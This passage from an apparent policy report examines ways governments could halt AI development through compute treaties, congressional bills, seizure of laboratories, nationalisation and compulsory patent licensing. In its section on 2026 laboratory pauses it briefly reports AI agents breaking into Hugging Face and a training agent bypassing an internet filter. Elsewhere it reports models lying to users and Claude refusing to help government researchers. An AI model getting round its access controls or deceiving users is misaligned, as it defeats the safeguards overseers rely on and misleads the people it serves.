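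The treaty has no end date, and the halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting it. Researchers in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would need a years-long record of solving the problems they set themselves. Experts would have to agree that the methods work on superintelligence. There would have to be strong controls on misuse and the spread of models, and further development would happen in a single project under worldwide monitoring. Governments might also want answers to mass unemployment and the concentration of power.

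None of these conditions is defined by a number. Under the draft, the head of the technical body can change a limit for 30 days in an emergency, but any longer change needs the approval of an executive council. The council acts by consensus and initially has only the United States and China as members, so either government could prolong the halt indefinitely.

### Why other proposals allow a thousand times more

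*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the limits in several proposals. Four set a figure for a ban: the treaty draft, the "pause button" of Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* (2025) by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* (2025) by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. A dash in the table means that the paper lists no limit.

| | Scher and colleagues | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Miotti and colleagues | Aguirre |
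|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training banned above | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Approval or licence needed above | 10²² FLOP | — | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Post-training | Banned above 10²³ FLOP | — | Licence for changes that add abilities | — |
| Clusters banned above | — | — | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second (10,000 H100s) | 10²⁰ FLOP per second (100,000 H100s) |
| Clusters monitored or licensed above | 16 H100s | — | 10¹⁷ FLOP per second (100 H100s) | 10¹⁸ FLOP per second (1,000 H100s) |

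Much of the thousandfold gap comes from different views of what a regulator could do. Miotti and Aguirre would have a regulator license every run between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP, with the ban above that range as a backstop. A licensed developer could use up to fifty times the compute of GPT-4. Scher and colleagues don't believe that a regulator could recognise a safe run at that scale, because nobody knows how to align very advanced systems, so they set their ban at a much lower limit.

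The lower figure also leaves more time before better methods overtake it. A factor of 1,000 equals a little over six years of progress if methods improve threefold each year, and less than two years if they improve sixtyfold, the top of the range that Barnett collected.

The gap is narrower than it looks, however, because Miotti and Aguirre also cap the speed of clusters. At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster at Miotti's cap would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. It could do only about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, so for any run a company would plan, the cap on speed takes effect long before the cap on size. Aguirre's speed cap is ten times higher, and a cluster at that cap would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about 290 days.

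A lower limit is harder to enforce because violating it takes less compute, so more people can do it, and in smaller buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites would be the first part of a control system to fail as the limit came down.

### Three bills in Congress

Nobody has introduced the treaty in any legislature, but Congress has three bills that would each stop something.

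The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act comes closest to the treaty. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes the bill as combining a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on developing advanced AI. The House version sets the threshold for the pause at 10²⁵ FLOP, half the compute used to train GPT-4, so the pause would cover any new frontier model. A licensing system would replace the pause once a new federal department was running and had issued clear rules and a process for reviewing models.

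Those terms are far easier to meet than the treaty's because they require administrative work rather than a scientific advance. Setting up a cabinet department still takes time. In 15 months under Biden's order, the Commerce Department did not finish even a rule on reporting, so the pause could easily last more than a year. It could also be short and achieve little, because the president would choose the department's head, and an administration that disliked the pause could end it by quickly issuing weak rules.

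The permanent ban has a different problem, because it depends on what a model can do. The summary defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The sponsors' later press release, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes it as exceeding people across most domains. The difference matters because one could argue that models already on sale meet the earlier wording. The bill also bans systems with "precursor" traits, including the ability to deceive people, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Scher and colleagues cite evidence that current models lie to their users. Casar says that the bill would not pause all AI, and the sponsors presumably don't mean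 to outlaw today's chatbots, but a court would have to work from the text.

Smaller models, existing data centres and most everyday use would continue. Tom's Guide notes that the department could order a dangerous system taken off the internet, altered or disabled. Individuals who broke the law would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be dissolved and forfeit assets.

On March 25, Sanders had introduced a less targeted bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez joined him in announcing it. The bill reportedly applies to sites above 20 megawatts and would bar upgrades as well as new buildings.

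This bill would not stop any training run. At 10.2 kilowatts per eight-chip server, a site just under 20 megawatts could power up to 15,700 H100s, before allowing for cooling. They would complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 18 days, and the largest existing data centres are much bigger than such a site. The moratorium would work slowly, by removing two of the three sources of growth in training compute: more chips and faster chips. Developers could still train for longer or move chips from serving customers to training.

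Cities, counties and states can also block construction by refusing planning permission, and some have done so temporarily. Their residents mostly worry about power, water and noise. In a poll by the Associated Press and two research centres, 53 per cent of Americans were very or extremely concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41 per cent a year earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. A builder blocked by a moratorium in one county goes to the next, so moratoriums slow AI development only if many places adopt them at once, and even then only in the United States.

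The AI Kill Switch Act would allow a much narrower halt. An emergency order would stop only the system involved in an incident. Every other system would keep running, and all training would continue, including training of that system's successor. The order could not stop copies that other people have downloaded, and neither could revoking a licence.

Of the three, the Kill Switch Act probably has the best prospects in the new Congress, because a Democrat and a Republican introduced it and it would require less of the industry than the other two. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that in September ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to speed up the pending bills on AI oversight. The Associated Press judged that month that the superintelligence ban faced "long odds" in the Republican Congress. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar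 Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that the ban's sponsors wanted Democrats to make it a top priority if they won both chambers, and Democrats have since won both.

Winning may not be enough, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Trump told the United Nations in September that he would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". The bill's natural allies are also divided. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but called for "a more measured approach". Unless Trump changes his mind, neither the ban nor the data-centre moratorium is likely to become law before his term ends in January 2029.

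### What the laboratories stopped in 2026

Two companies stopped some of their training in 2026 without a law requiring it. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its newest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, Axios reported in August in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company also delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until August 28. Six days after restarting, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship. Anthropic wrote on August 31, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

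OpenAI's next pause was wider. On September 20 an agent in a training run bypassed a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said that it would pause other training, evaluation and inference "with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. It set no date for resuming, which would depend on OpenAI's own confidence that it had added enough safeguards.

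Nobody outside the companies could check any of this. The research groups METR and Redwood investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, but reconstructing an incident is different from confirming that chips are idle. In September Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Evaluators with enough access could at least report when a pause began and ended.

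Sanders' office claimed in early September that none of the companies had taken "meaningful steps" to back up their talk of pausing, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. That was unfair to OpenAI, which had already stopped some of its training twice, though with little delay to its products. The episodes show that a developer can stop a large run and restart it within weeks, so complying with a halt is technically easy. They also show that a simple compute limit is a poor match for what alarmed the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic paused certain kinds of training and testing, in which models act through tools, whatever the size of the run. A ban on new models above 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP would not have singled out those activities. The treaty's ceiling on post-training might have done so, if the runs were large enough.

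A company that stops alone also loses ground to the others. Anthropic's revised safety policy of February 2026 dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as supporting a pause if he knew that other companies and countries would join, and Amodei as favouring an attempt to slow down on similar terms. If they mean it, a compulsory halt would provide the coordination they want but cannot arrange themselves.

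### A jump when the halt ends

One objection to a halt is that it makes the eventual danger worse, because chips and ideas may keep accumulating while training is stopped. When the halt ends or somebody breaks it, the first developer to move could then make several years' progress in one step, without anyone having had the chance to learn from intermediate models.

The size of the possible jump can be estimated from recent trends. Developers have lately used 1.7 times as many chips each year, and the chips have become 1.4 times as fast, so total computing speed has grown about 2.4 times a year. If this continued through a five-year halt and methods kept improving threefold a year, a developer's hardware would end up about 76 times as fast, and each operation would achieve as much as 243 do now. Together, these gains make a factor of more than 18,000, which is larger than the growth in training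 compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The estimate is on the high side, because companies would buy fewer chips if they could not train on them, but even a tenth of that jump would be very large.

The strength of the objection depends on what the halt restricts besides training. The treaty would also restrict research, and Koopmanschap and Barten list caps on chip production in both the treaty draft and the proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues. If the research restrictions and chip caps both worked perfectly, almost no progress would accumulate during the halt. A research ban alone would leave the factor of 76 from hardware. The data-centre moratorium would hold back hardware but not research. The sponsors' summary of the superintelligence bill mentions neither a cap on chips nor a general limit on research, so the objection would apply most strongly to a long pause under that bill.

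In an orderly exit, governments could also spread the jump over time by raising the limit tenfold, testing the models that developers then trained, and waiting before raising it again. The treaty allows such changes.

If the treaty collapsed, no such steps would be possible. A site with 100,000 H100s needs only seven hours to perform 10²⁴ FLOP and 29 days to perform 10²⁶. A government that expelled the inspectors from one large data centre could break the ban the same day and have a frontier model within a month or so. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger, and write that if governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country that broke away might need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others plenty of time to react. They chose to rely on inspection and the threat of enforcement instead, so that people could keep using existing models. That is a reasonable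 compromise, but it makes the world safer only while the treaty holds.

### Exit and cost

Critics can fairly say that the treaty offers no way out of the halt, because the conditions for lifting it are vague and either great power can block its end. The halt would also prevent researchers from gathering some of the evidence needed to lift it. Scher and colleagues want to see years of success in alignment research first, but they expect much harder problems to appear only in more advanced systems. Researchers confined to existing models and small new ones would build their record on the easier problems. The monitored international project is supposed to fill this gap by advancing with great care, so the decisive test would come after the general halt had ended.

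Some people at the laboratories hope for a much shorter pause, in which AI systems would do the alignment research themselves. The draft argues that early systems may not be able to solve the problem, and that more capable ones may not be trustworthy enough to work on it. But it accepts that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially. The argument for an open-ended halt is that nobody knows how hard the problem is, and governments can always end a long halt early. A fixed term that both governments had to renew would make it clearer how the halt ends and give every developer a date to prepare for.

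Scher and colleagues list most of the drawbacks themselves: lost benefits from better AI, losses to industry and financial markets, the end of the American lead, and the risk that inspectors leak secrets. They also admit that a government could abuse the power to monitor computing and track researchers. They reply that people would keep the AI they already have, that medical and other specialised systems could get exemptions, and that a company which built a controllable superintelligence would give perhaps ten people far more power than any inspector would have.

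Their main reply is that many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10 per cent, and that no government tolerates anything like that risk from a nuclear plant. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more, which implies that most respondents put it below 10 per cent. For anyone who accepts a figure that high and thinks a halt would greatly reduce it, almost no economic cost is too high. Someone who puts the risk at one in 10,000 might reasonably care more about the medicines that a halt would delay.

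The burden of a halt also depends on where the limit is set. A ban on training above 10²⁷ FLOP would affect a few very rich companies. A ban above 10²⁴ would have covered 50 to 100 models that already existed in mid-2025, and the rule on clusters would apply to anyone with 17 or more H100s.

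## Seizing laboratories and data centres

A halt leaves the company with everything it needs to start again. A government that doubts the company will keep to the halt, or that wants to run the work itself, could seize the laboratory. States have seized research facilities before, and what they gained depended on whether they wanted to use the facility or close it, and on whether they also got the staff who understood the equipment.

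### Radio stations, laboratories, cyclotrons and steel mills

On April 6, 1917, the day the United States entered the First World War, President Wilson ordered the Navy to take over the country's wireless stations. The Radio Act of 1912 let the president close or control any station in wartime if the government paid just compensation. Captain Linwood Howeth's *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (1963) counts 53 commercial stations that joined the Navy's network. Many of their operators enrolled in the Naval Reserve and kept working. Most of the inventors stayed where they were. General Electric kept its laboratory and its engineers, who built a powerful new transmitter for a New Jersey station that the Navy had taken from the American Marconi company.

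The Navy also freed manufacturers from a patent stalemate. The triode, the vacuum tube that made long-distance radio practical, combined inventions belonging to rival companies, and after a court ruling in 1916 none of them could lawfully make it alone. The Navy told its suppliers to use whatever patents they needed and promised to cover any claims. In July 1918 Congress went further and barred patent owners from suing contractors over government work. They could sue only the government, and only for money. The stalemate came back after the war, when Congress refused the Navy's request to keep control of radio and the Navy returned the stations it had not bought. Hugh Aitken describes in *The Continuous Wave* (1985) how General Electric and the telephone company AT&T agreed in 1920 to share their patents, after the Navy had pressed them to settle.

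German owners had no court to appeal to in 1945. The occupying powers took equipment, documents and patents by right of conquest and called much of it reparations. Soviet crews dismantled entire plants, and Norman Naimark's *The Russians in Germany* (1995) describes how wasteful the removals were. In October 1946 Soviet troops put more than 2,000 German specialists and their families on trains in a single operation. The United States brought over about 1,600 specialists in the years after the war, on contracts that often led to citizenship.

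The optical company Carl Zeiss shows what each side gained. The US Army captured its home town, Jena, but had to hand it over to the Soviet Union. When the Americans left in June 1945, they took about 80 of the firm's managers and scientists with them. The Soviet authorities later removed most of the machinery and a smaller share of the staff. The group in the west started again with almost no plant and built a leading optical company. In Jena, the remaining workers rebuilt the old factory. The Soviet Union did get a working camera factory in Kiev, but Zeiss specialists were there to teach people to use the Zeiss tools. Douglas O'Reagan finds a similar pattern across several industries in *Taking Nazi Technology* (2019). Firms that received German reports and drawings often could not do much with them until they had talked to the people who produced them.

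The American occupiers of Japan wanted to end research rather than acquire it. On November 24, 1945, on orders from Washington, soldiers began destroying the country's five cyclotrons, which were particle accelerators used in nuclear physics. The army threw the two that belonged to the physicist Yoshio Nishina into Tokyo Bay, although the occupation authorities had earlier let him use one for biology and medicine. American scientists protested that a cyclotron was a research instrument and no threat to anyone, and within weeks the Secretary of War, Robert Patterson, admitted that the order had been a mistake. The staff remained free, but the Allies limited what they could study. Dong-Won Kim's biography *Yoshio Nishina* (2007) describes the group's long struggle to recover, and Nishina's institute had a small cyclotron again in 1952. Meanwhile, with little more than pen and paper, his former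 colleague Sin-Itiro Tomonaga did theoretical work that later won a Nobel Prize.

President Truman's seizure of the steel mills in April 1952 was the only one of the four to fail in court. With the United States fighting in Korea and steelworkers about to strike, Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the industry. Sawyer appointed the companies' own presidents to run the mills for the government, and the workers kept working. The companies sued, and on June 2 the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that the president had no power to seize the mills. The government returned them, and the workers went on strike for 53 days. Maeva Marcus tells the story in *Truman and the Steel Seizure Case* (1977).

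Equipment was the easiest thing to seize in all four cases, but the new owner needed skilled people to use it. The steel and radio operations kept running because their staff stayed. Destroying equipment delayed Japanese experiments by about seven years but left the knowledge intact.

AI differs from the historical cases in two ways. AI chips are standard products, so any competent team could use a seized cluster, whereas few people could have run Nishina's cyclotron. A seized model would also work at once for anyone with the hardware to run it. A government could therefore take over today's best model in a day, but it would still need the laboratory's researchers to make the next one.

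War helped governments seize property, but the steel case shows that being at war was not enough. Truman had no statute authorising him to take the steel mills, whereas Wilson had one for his seizures.

### What American law allows

Courts now judge presidential seizures mainly by Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in *Youngstown*. A president who acts with Congress's authorisation has the most power. If Congress has said nothing, the outcome is uncertain. If the president acts against Congress's expressed or implied will, his power is "at its lowest ebb". Truman was in that last position, because in 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and decided against it. Congress had also passed two laws that allowed some seizures by set procedures, and Truman had followed neither.

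No statute authorises a president to seize an AI laboratory as such. Four older laws come closest.

| Law | What the president can do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Make companies accept defence orders and fill them first; allocate materials, services and facilities | No longer allows the government to take property |
| Selective Service Act | Take over a plant whose owner refuses an order for the armed forces | Covers goods that Congress has authorised only for military or atomic-energy use; the government must pay |
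| Communications Act | Control radio stations in an emergency, and wire networks in war or under threat of war | Written for communications; the government must pay |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Freeze property in which foreigners have an interest | Needs a threat largely from abroad; confiscation requires armed hostilities or an attack, and reaches only foreign property |

The Defense Production Act of 1950 originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953. Under the powers that remain, an official could still order a cloud provider to give the government's work priority on its chips, or order a laboratory to supply its model to the army. It is less clear whether an official could use the act to make a laboratory change a model. The rules let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, and a company could argue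 that a version of its model without safeguards is a different product.

The Communications Act contains the successor to the power Wilson had in 1917. The government might argue that a data centre is part of a wire network because customers reach it by cable. But data centres mostly do computing, and after *Youngstown* a court would probably want clearer wording from Congress before letting the president take one over.

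Even a lawful seizure costs money, because the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation, normally market value, when it takes private property for public use. The rule also covers temporary control. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the Supreme Court made the government pay for losses at a mine it had seized to prevent a strike. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Court held that trade secrets can be property, so an owner could probably claim for weights and unpublished training methods as well as buildings. Compensation makes a seizure expensive but need not delay it, since the government can usually take the property first and pay later.

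A government owes no compensation when it confiscates property because of the owner's crime. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would allow this kind of confiscation. Its licence would be a company charter, as Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. A company that broke the law could lose its authorisation to operate and forfeit intellectual property and assets connected to the violation, according to Tom's Guide.

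In the summary they published three weeks before introducing the bill, Sanders and Casar threatened companies with a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explained as forced dissolution. Dissolution would be much harsher than the loss of a charter, because a company that lost only its permission to build advanced AI could still sell other products and keep its staff. Under the summary, the department would also have to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, as the army destroyed the cyclotrons.

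These penalties would mostly come too late to control training. Prosecutors have to find a violation before they can punish it, and a company would fight a forfeiture this large for years. It could argue that the forfeiture violates the Constitution's ban on excessive fines. If the company had rented its chips, the data centre's owner could ask for them back by arguing that it knew nothing of the offence. Forfeiture would work better as a threat, because investors and landlords would have a strong reason to avoid an illegal training run.

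### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried to make Anthropic accept new contract terms without seizing any of the company's property. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to require that AI contracts allow any lawful use, and on February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these dates from the later court opinion.

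Amodei refused on February 26. He wrote that the department had threatened both to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act to remove the safeguards. He argued that these threats contradicted each other because the department was treating Claude as both essential to national security and a danger.

Hegseth chose the label, declaring on March 3 that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. The label allowed the department to keep contractors from using Claude in defence work, but Anthropic could still sell to everyone else.

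Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic challenged the label in two courts, and it won only one of the cases. In August a federal court in California rejected the first designation, which was made under a statute on the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). The court issued a permanent injunction and, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy.

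The second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, refers to the risk that "any person" might sabotage or manipulate a product. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 that this wording covers a supplier with no hostile intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the judges pointed out that Claude had once refused to help researchers at a government agency, and that Anthropic had objected that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. They attributed Hegseth's decision to the failed contract talks, not to Anthropic's public statements. The dissenting judge would have required malice. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

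The department had also skipped the notice that the statute requires before an exclusion. The court excused this, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer note that the court cited the war with Iran, which began within days of the dispute. Judges were much less forgiving of Truman in 1952, but he had tried to run an industry without statutory authority, whereas a statute let Hegseth choose what his department bought.

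The label did little to change Anthropic's behaviour. The company went to court instead of accepting the new term. It kept its weights, staff and other customers, while the department began removing a model it had kept using after the designation. But the pressure may have worked on others. The Center for American Progress notes that OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems a day after the government acted against Anthropic, and suggests that OpenAI took note. A buyer loses little by punishing one supplier when another is ready to replace it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that agencies could now use the same power against any American supplier whose restrictions interfere with government operations.

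In the same ruling, the judges found that the way Anthropic trained Claude could limit military operations even if the company had no access to the model after delivery. A government that seized the weights would have the same problem, because the model's tendency to refuse is stored in them. Further training could remove the refusals with little compute, but doing this without damaging the model's other abilities takes skill, and the people with the most experience of that model would be the seized company's staff.

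### Taking over one laboratory

Suppose Congress did authorise the seizure of a single frontier laboratory, and federal agents arrived one morning with a valid order.

If the US government seized an AI laboratory, it would find few chips in the offices. Laboratories rent much of their computing from cloud companies, so the government would also acquire a set of rental contracts. It could keep paying the rent, or use the Defense Production Act to give its own work priority. Seizing the data centre as well would mean compensating a second company and disrupting other customers with chips in the same buildings. If the government only wanted to stop the laboratory's training, it would only need to order the cloud company to close the laboratory's account. It would need another government's help to seize any chips the laboratory rents abroad.

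A terabyte of model weights takes 13 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit connection. The laboratory needs copies wherever it serves customers, and its cloud partners may hold some of them. Agents could secure every copy on the company's list and still not know whether an employee had made another. An hour's warning would be enough time to make one, so the government would have to plan the seizure in secret, which is difficult because it needs an act of Congress. A stray copy would be a leak for a government that wants to use the model, but it would defeat a seizure meant to keep anyone from having it.

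If the US government seized a laboratory, every researcher could resign the same day, because the Thirteenth Amendment forbids forced labour. Staff can also organise quickly. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened within days to move to Microsoft, and the board took him back. California, where most of the leading laboratories are, does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Trade-secret law would forbid departing researchers to take files but would let them use their general skills. Some researchers would stay out of patriotism or for good pay. Others might be unable to stay, because a government project could require a security clearance, which foreign citizens usually cannot get.

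A government could leave the managers in charge, as Sawyer did. That worked in the steel mills for eight weeks, when everybody expected the owners to return and the work was routine. It would work less well for research, because resentful employees may contribute fewer ideas.

Businesses that have built a laboratory's model into their products need it to be available around the clock. After the export order in June 2026, Anthropic's customers lost access to its two most advanced models for more than two weeks. A government that seized a laboratory and kept the service running would need the company's engineers on call, and under *Pewee Coal* it might have to cover any losses. If it closed the service, customers would move to another laboratory and the seized one would lose their revenue.

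By the evening of the seizure, the government would have a working model and would owe a large bill. Within months it might struggle to improve the model, while rivals hired the laboratory's former staff. Seizing one laboratory would therefore mostly move frontier research to the others. To stop the research, the government would have to act against all of them at once. It could do that more easily by cutting off their computing, provided Congress had given it the power.

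### Public ownership

Those problems are easier to manage if the government takes over by agreement. The usual model is the American nuclear weapons laboratories, which the government owns and private contractors run. The University of California managed Los Alamos for decades, so the scientists there worked for a university on a federal site. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the government would eventually direct a single project of this kind, with the companies' cooperation. He argued that no start-up could protect its model weights from a determined foreign intelligence service, and that decisions about superintelligence should be made by a chain of command that answers to voters.

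Supporters of nationalisation can also argue that a single public owner could pause without losing ground to an American competitor. Anthropic gave this problem as its reason for weakening its promise to pause. A public owner also has no shareholders pressing for a release. If AI replaces much human work, the profits would go to everyone.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would have the Energy Department test advanced models and draw up options for overseeing superintelligence. Those options could include nationalisation, though the bill would not itself nationalise anything.

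In June 2026 U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would give the Treasury new shares in each covered company until it held half the equity. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) puts the threshold for coverage at $200 million in annual gross receipts. A larger firm would first have to separate its AI business from the rest. Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year, according to Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026).

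By that estimate, buying the companies outright would cost about $14 trillion, roughly twice what the federal government spends in a year. The bill avoids this cost by classifying the transfer as a tax. The companies would surely argue that a tax payable in half their shares is a taking, and the courts would have to decide.

Owning half of a company does not stop it from developing AI. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, presents the fund as a way for the public to share the wealth from AI. A fund that pays voters a yearly dividend from AI profits would give them a reason to oppose the pause that Sanders proposed three months later.

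Critics told Beecher Local that the stake would handicap American companies and drive them abroad. Moving a laboratory would be harder than they suggest, because it needs enormous data centres and American officials control the export of the best chips. Individual researchers, however, can leave easily. In *The Big AI State*, Chen points out that the Trump administration already takes shares in companies that supply the AI industry. He wants critics to redirect that power towards workers and the public rather than give it up. So far the government's stakes are in suppliers, and a stake in a chipmaker gives it little say over what a laboratory trains.

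The best argument against nationalisation is that it would concentrate power. A single owner that also commands the army and the police would replace companies that compete with one another and that courts and regulators can restrain. The Center for American Progress objects to any president having sole control even over the release of models, and wants any restriction to be subject to judicial review and possibly a congressional override. Full ownership would give a president far more control, including over what the model refuses to do, and no independent company would be left to defend the contract terms that Anthropic defended in 2026. A government that owned the only frontier laboratory would also be a poor judge of whether its own work was safe, and other countries would probably see the project as military and speed up their own.

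Nationalisation could still make sense if officials believed that the main danger was a foreign state stealing the weights, or that an uncontrollable system was close. They would need the researchers' cooperation, which they would be more likely to get by negotiating than by sending agents. If the aim is to stop training, nationalisation adds little to a legal halt that covers the data centres, and it costs far more.

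## Impounding patents and inventions

A government can take control of a laboratory's inventions without running the laboratory, and in the past governments have usually done so through patents. A patent is a bargain in which an inventor publishes how an invention works and in return may stop others from using it, nowadays for about 20 years. The United States has overridden both parts of this bargain. After the First World War it took patents from German chemical firms so that American firms could use them, and a state that wanted to break up a monopoly in AI might do the same. During the Second World War it ordered thousands of its own inventors to keep their work secret so that enemies could not use it. A state might copy those secrecy orders to slow AI down.

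### German patents for American firms

Before 1914 German firms were far ahead in synthetic chemistry. Between 1900 and 1910 they received 70 per cent of US patents on synthetic organic compounds, which include most dyes and many medicines. In October 1917 Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act, which put enemy property under an official called the Alien Property Custodian and let American firms use enemy-owned patents that would help the war effort. *Compulsory Licensing* (Moser and Voena, 2009) traces how the terms became harsher. From March 1918 the Custodian could sell the property, and that November, a week before the Armistice, Congress provided for the confiscation of all enemy-owned patents.

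The United States took 4,706 patents from German owners, and American firms obtained licences to 1,246 of them, according to *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?* (Baten, Bianchi and Moser, 2015). Bayer and BASF had owned 859 of the licensed patents. Economists call these licences compulsory because the owner cannot refuse them.

A new private corporation, the Chemical Foundation, bought most of the patents and issued the licences. Its shareholders came from the American chemical industry, but it had to license any genuine American applicant on equal terms. It paid only about $270,000 for the patents and collected nearly $700,000 in royalties. Francis Garvan, the Custodian who sold the patents, was also the foundation's president. The government later sued to undo the sale. In *United States v. Chemical Foundation* (1926), the Supreme Court upheld it, holding that Congress may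 confiscate enemy property without compensation and that courts should presume officials have acted properly. A government that wanted an American laboratory's patents could not rely on this ruling, because an American owner is entitled to compensation.

American chemistry improved after 1918 for many reasons, including tariffs and better universities, so Moser and Voena looked for the effect of the licences by comparing narrow fields within chemistry. They measured how much more the number of patents by American inventors rose in fields where an American firm had licensed at least one German patent than in fields where none had. The published version, Moser and Voena (2012), covers nearly 130,000 chemical inventions and finds that licensing increased American invention by 20 per cent.

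The 2009 draft describes several checks on the result. French inventors, who could not get the licences, showed no similar increase. American firms chose which patents to license, which could have distorted the comparison, but the estimate fell only slightly when Moser and Voena used all the patents on offer. The effect was slow to appear and was strongest for patents applied for from about 1929, eight or nine years after firms had taken most of the licences. At the chemical company Du Pont, the firm's own licences had about four times as much effect as other firms' licences, which suggests that people learned mainly by making the products themselves.

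Opponents of compulsory licences say that inventors who lose their patents will invent less. To test this, Baten and colleagues sorted German chemical patents from 1900 to 1930 into 212 fields, 101 of which included a patent licensed in America. In an average field of that group, German inventors made 10.77 successful applications a year up to 1918 and 16.49 afterwards. In the other 111 fields the average rose from 5.05 to 5.54. The licensed fields therefore gained more by

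(16.49 − 10.77) − (5.54 − 5.05) = 5.23 applications a year.

Baten and colleagues put the gain at 2.97 applications, or 28 per cent of the earlier average, after controlling for other influences such as changes in patenting by foreigners. These figures come from the 2015 working paper, and the estimates differ in other versions of the study. Competition is the most likely explanation, since the increase was largest in fields that previously had little of it.

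Some of the extra patents were probably defensive. Patents that owners valued enough to renew for at least five years increased by 17 per cent. Patenting in the licensed fields may also have started to grow slightly faster before 1918. The German firms lost only their American patents, so the study doesn't show how inventors would react to losing all their patents.

### What the patents left out

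The confiscated patents were poor instructions. During a court case in 1923, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia tried to make a gout drug, cincophen, from the German patents and failed. BASF's patents on the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia for fertiliser and explosives, detailed the temperatures and pressures but contained little about the catalysts or how to prepare them. American firms took nearly a decade to reproduce the process.

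Buying a whole company did not always give the buyer the know-how to make its products. In December 1918 the American firm Sterling Products paid $5.3 million at auction for Bayer's US business, including its factory, patents and trademarks. *The Aspirin Wars* (Charles Mann and Mark Plummer, 1991) describes how Sterling struggled to make many of Bayer's drugs other than aspirin. In 1923 Sterling agreed to give the German company half the profits on those drugs in return for technical help.

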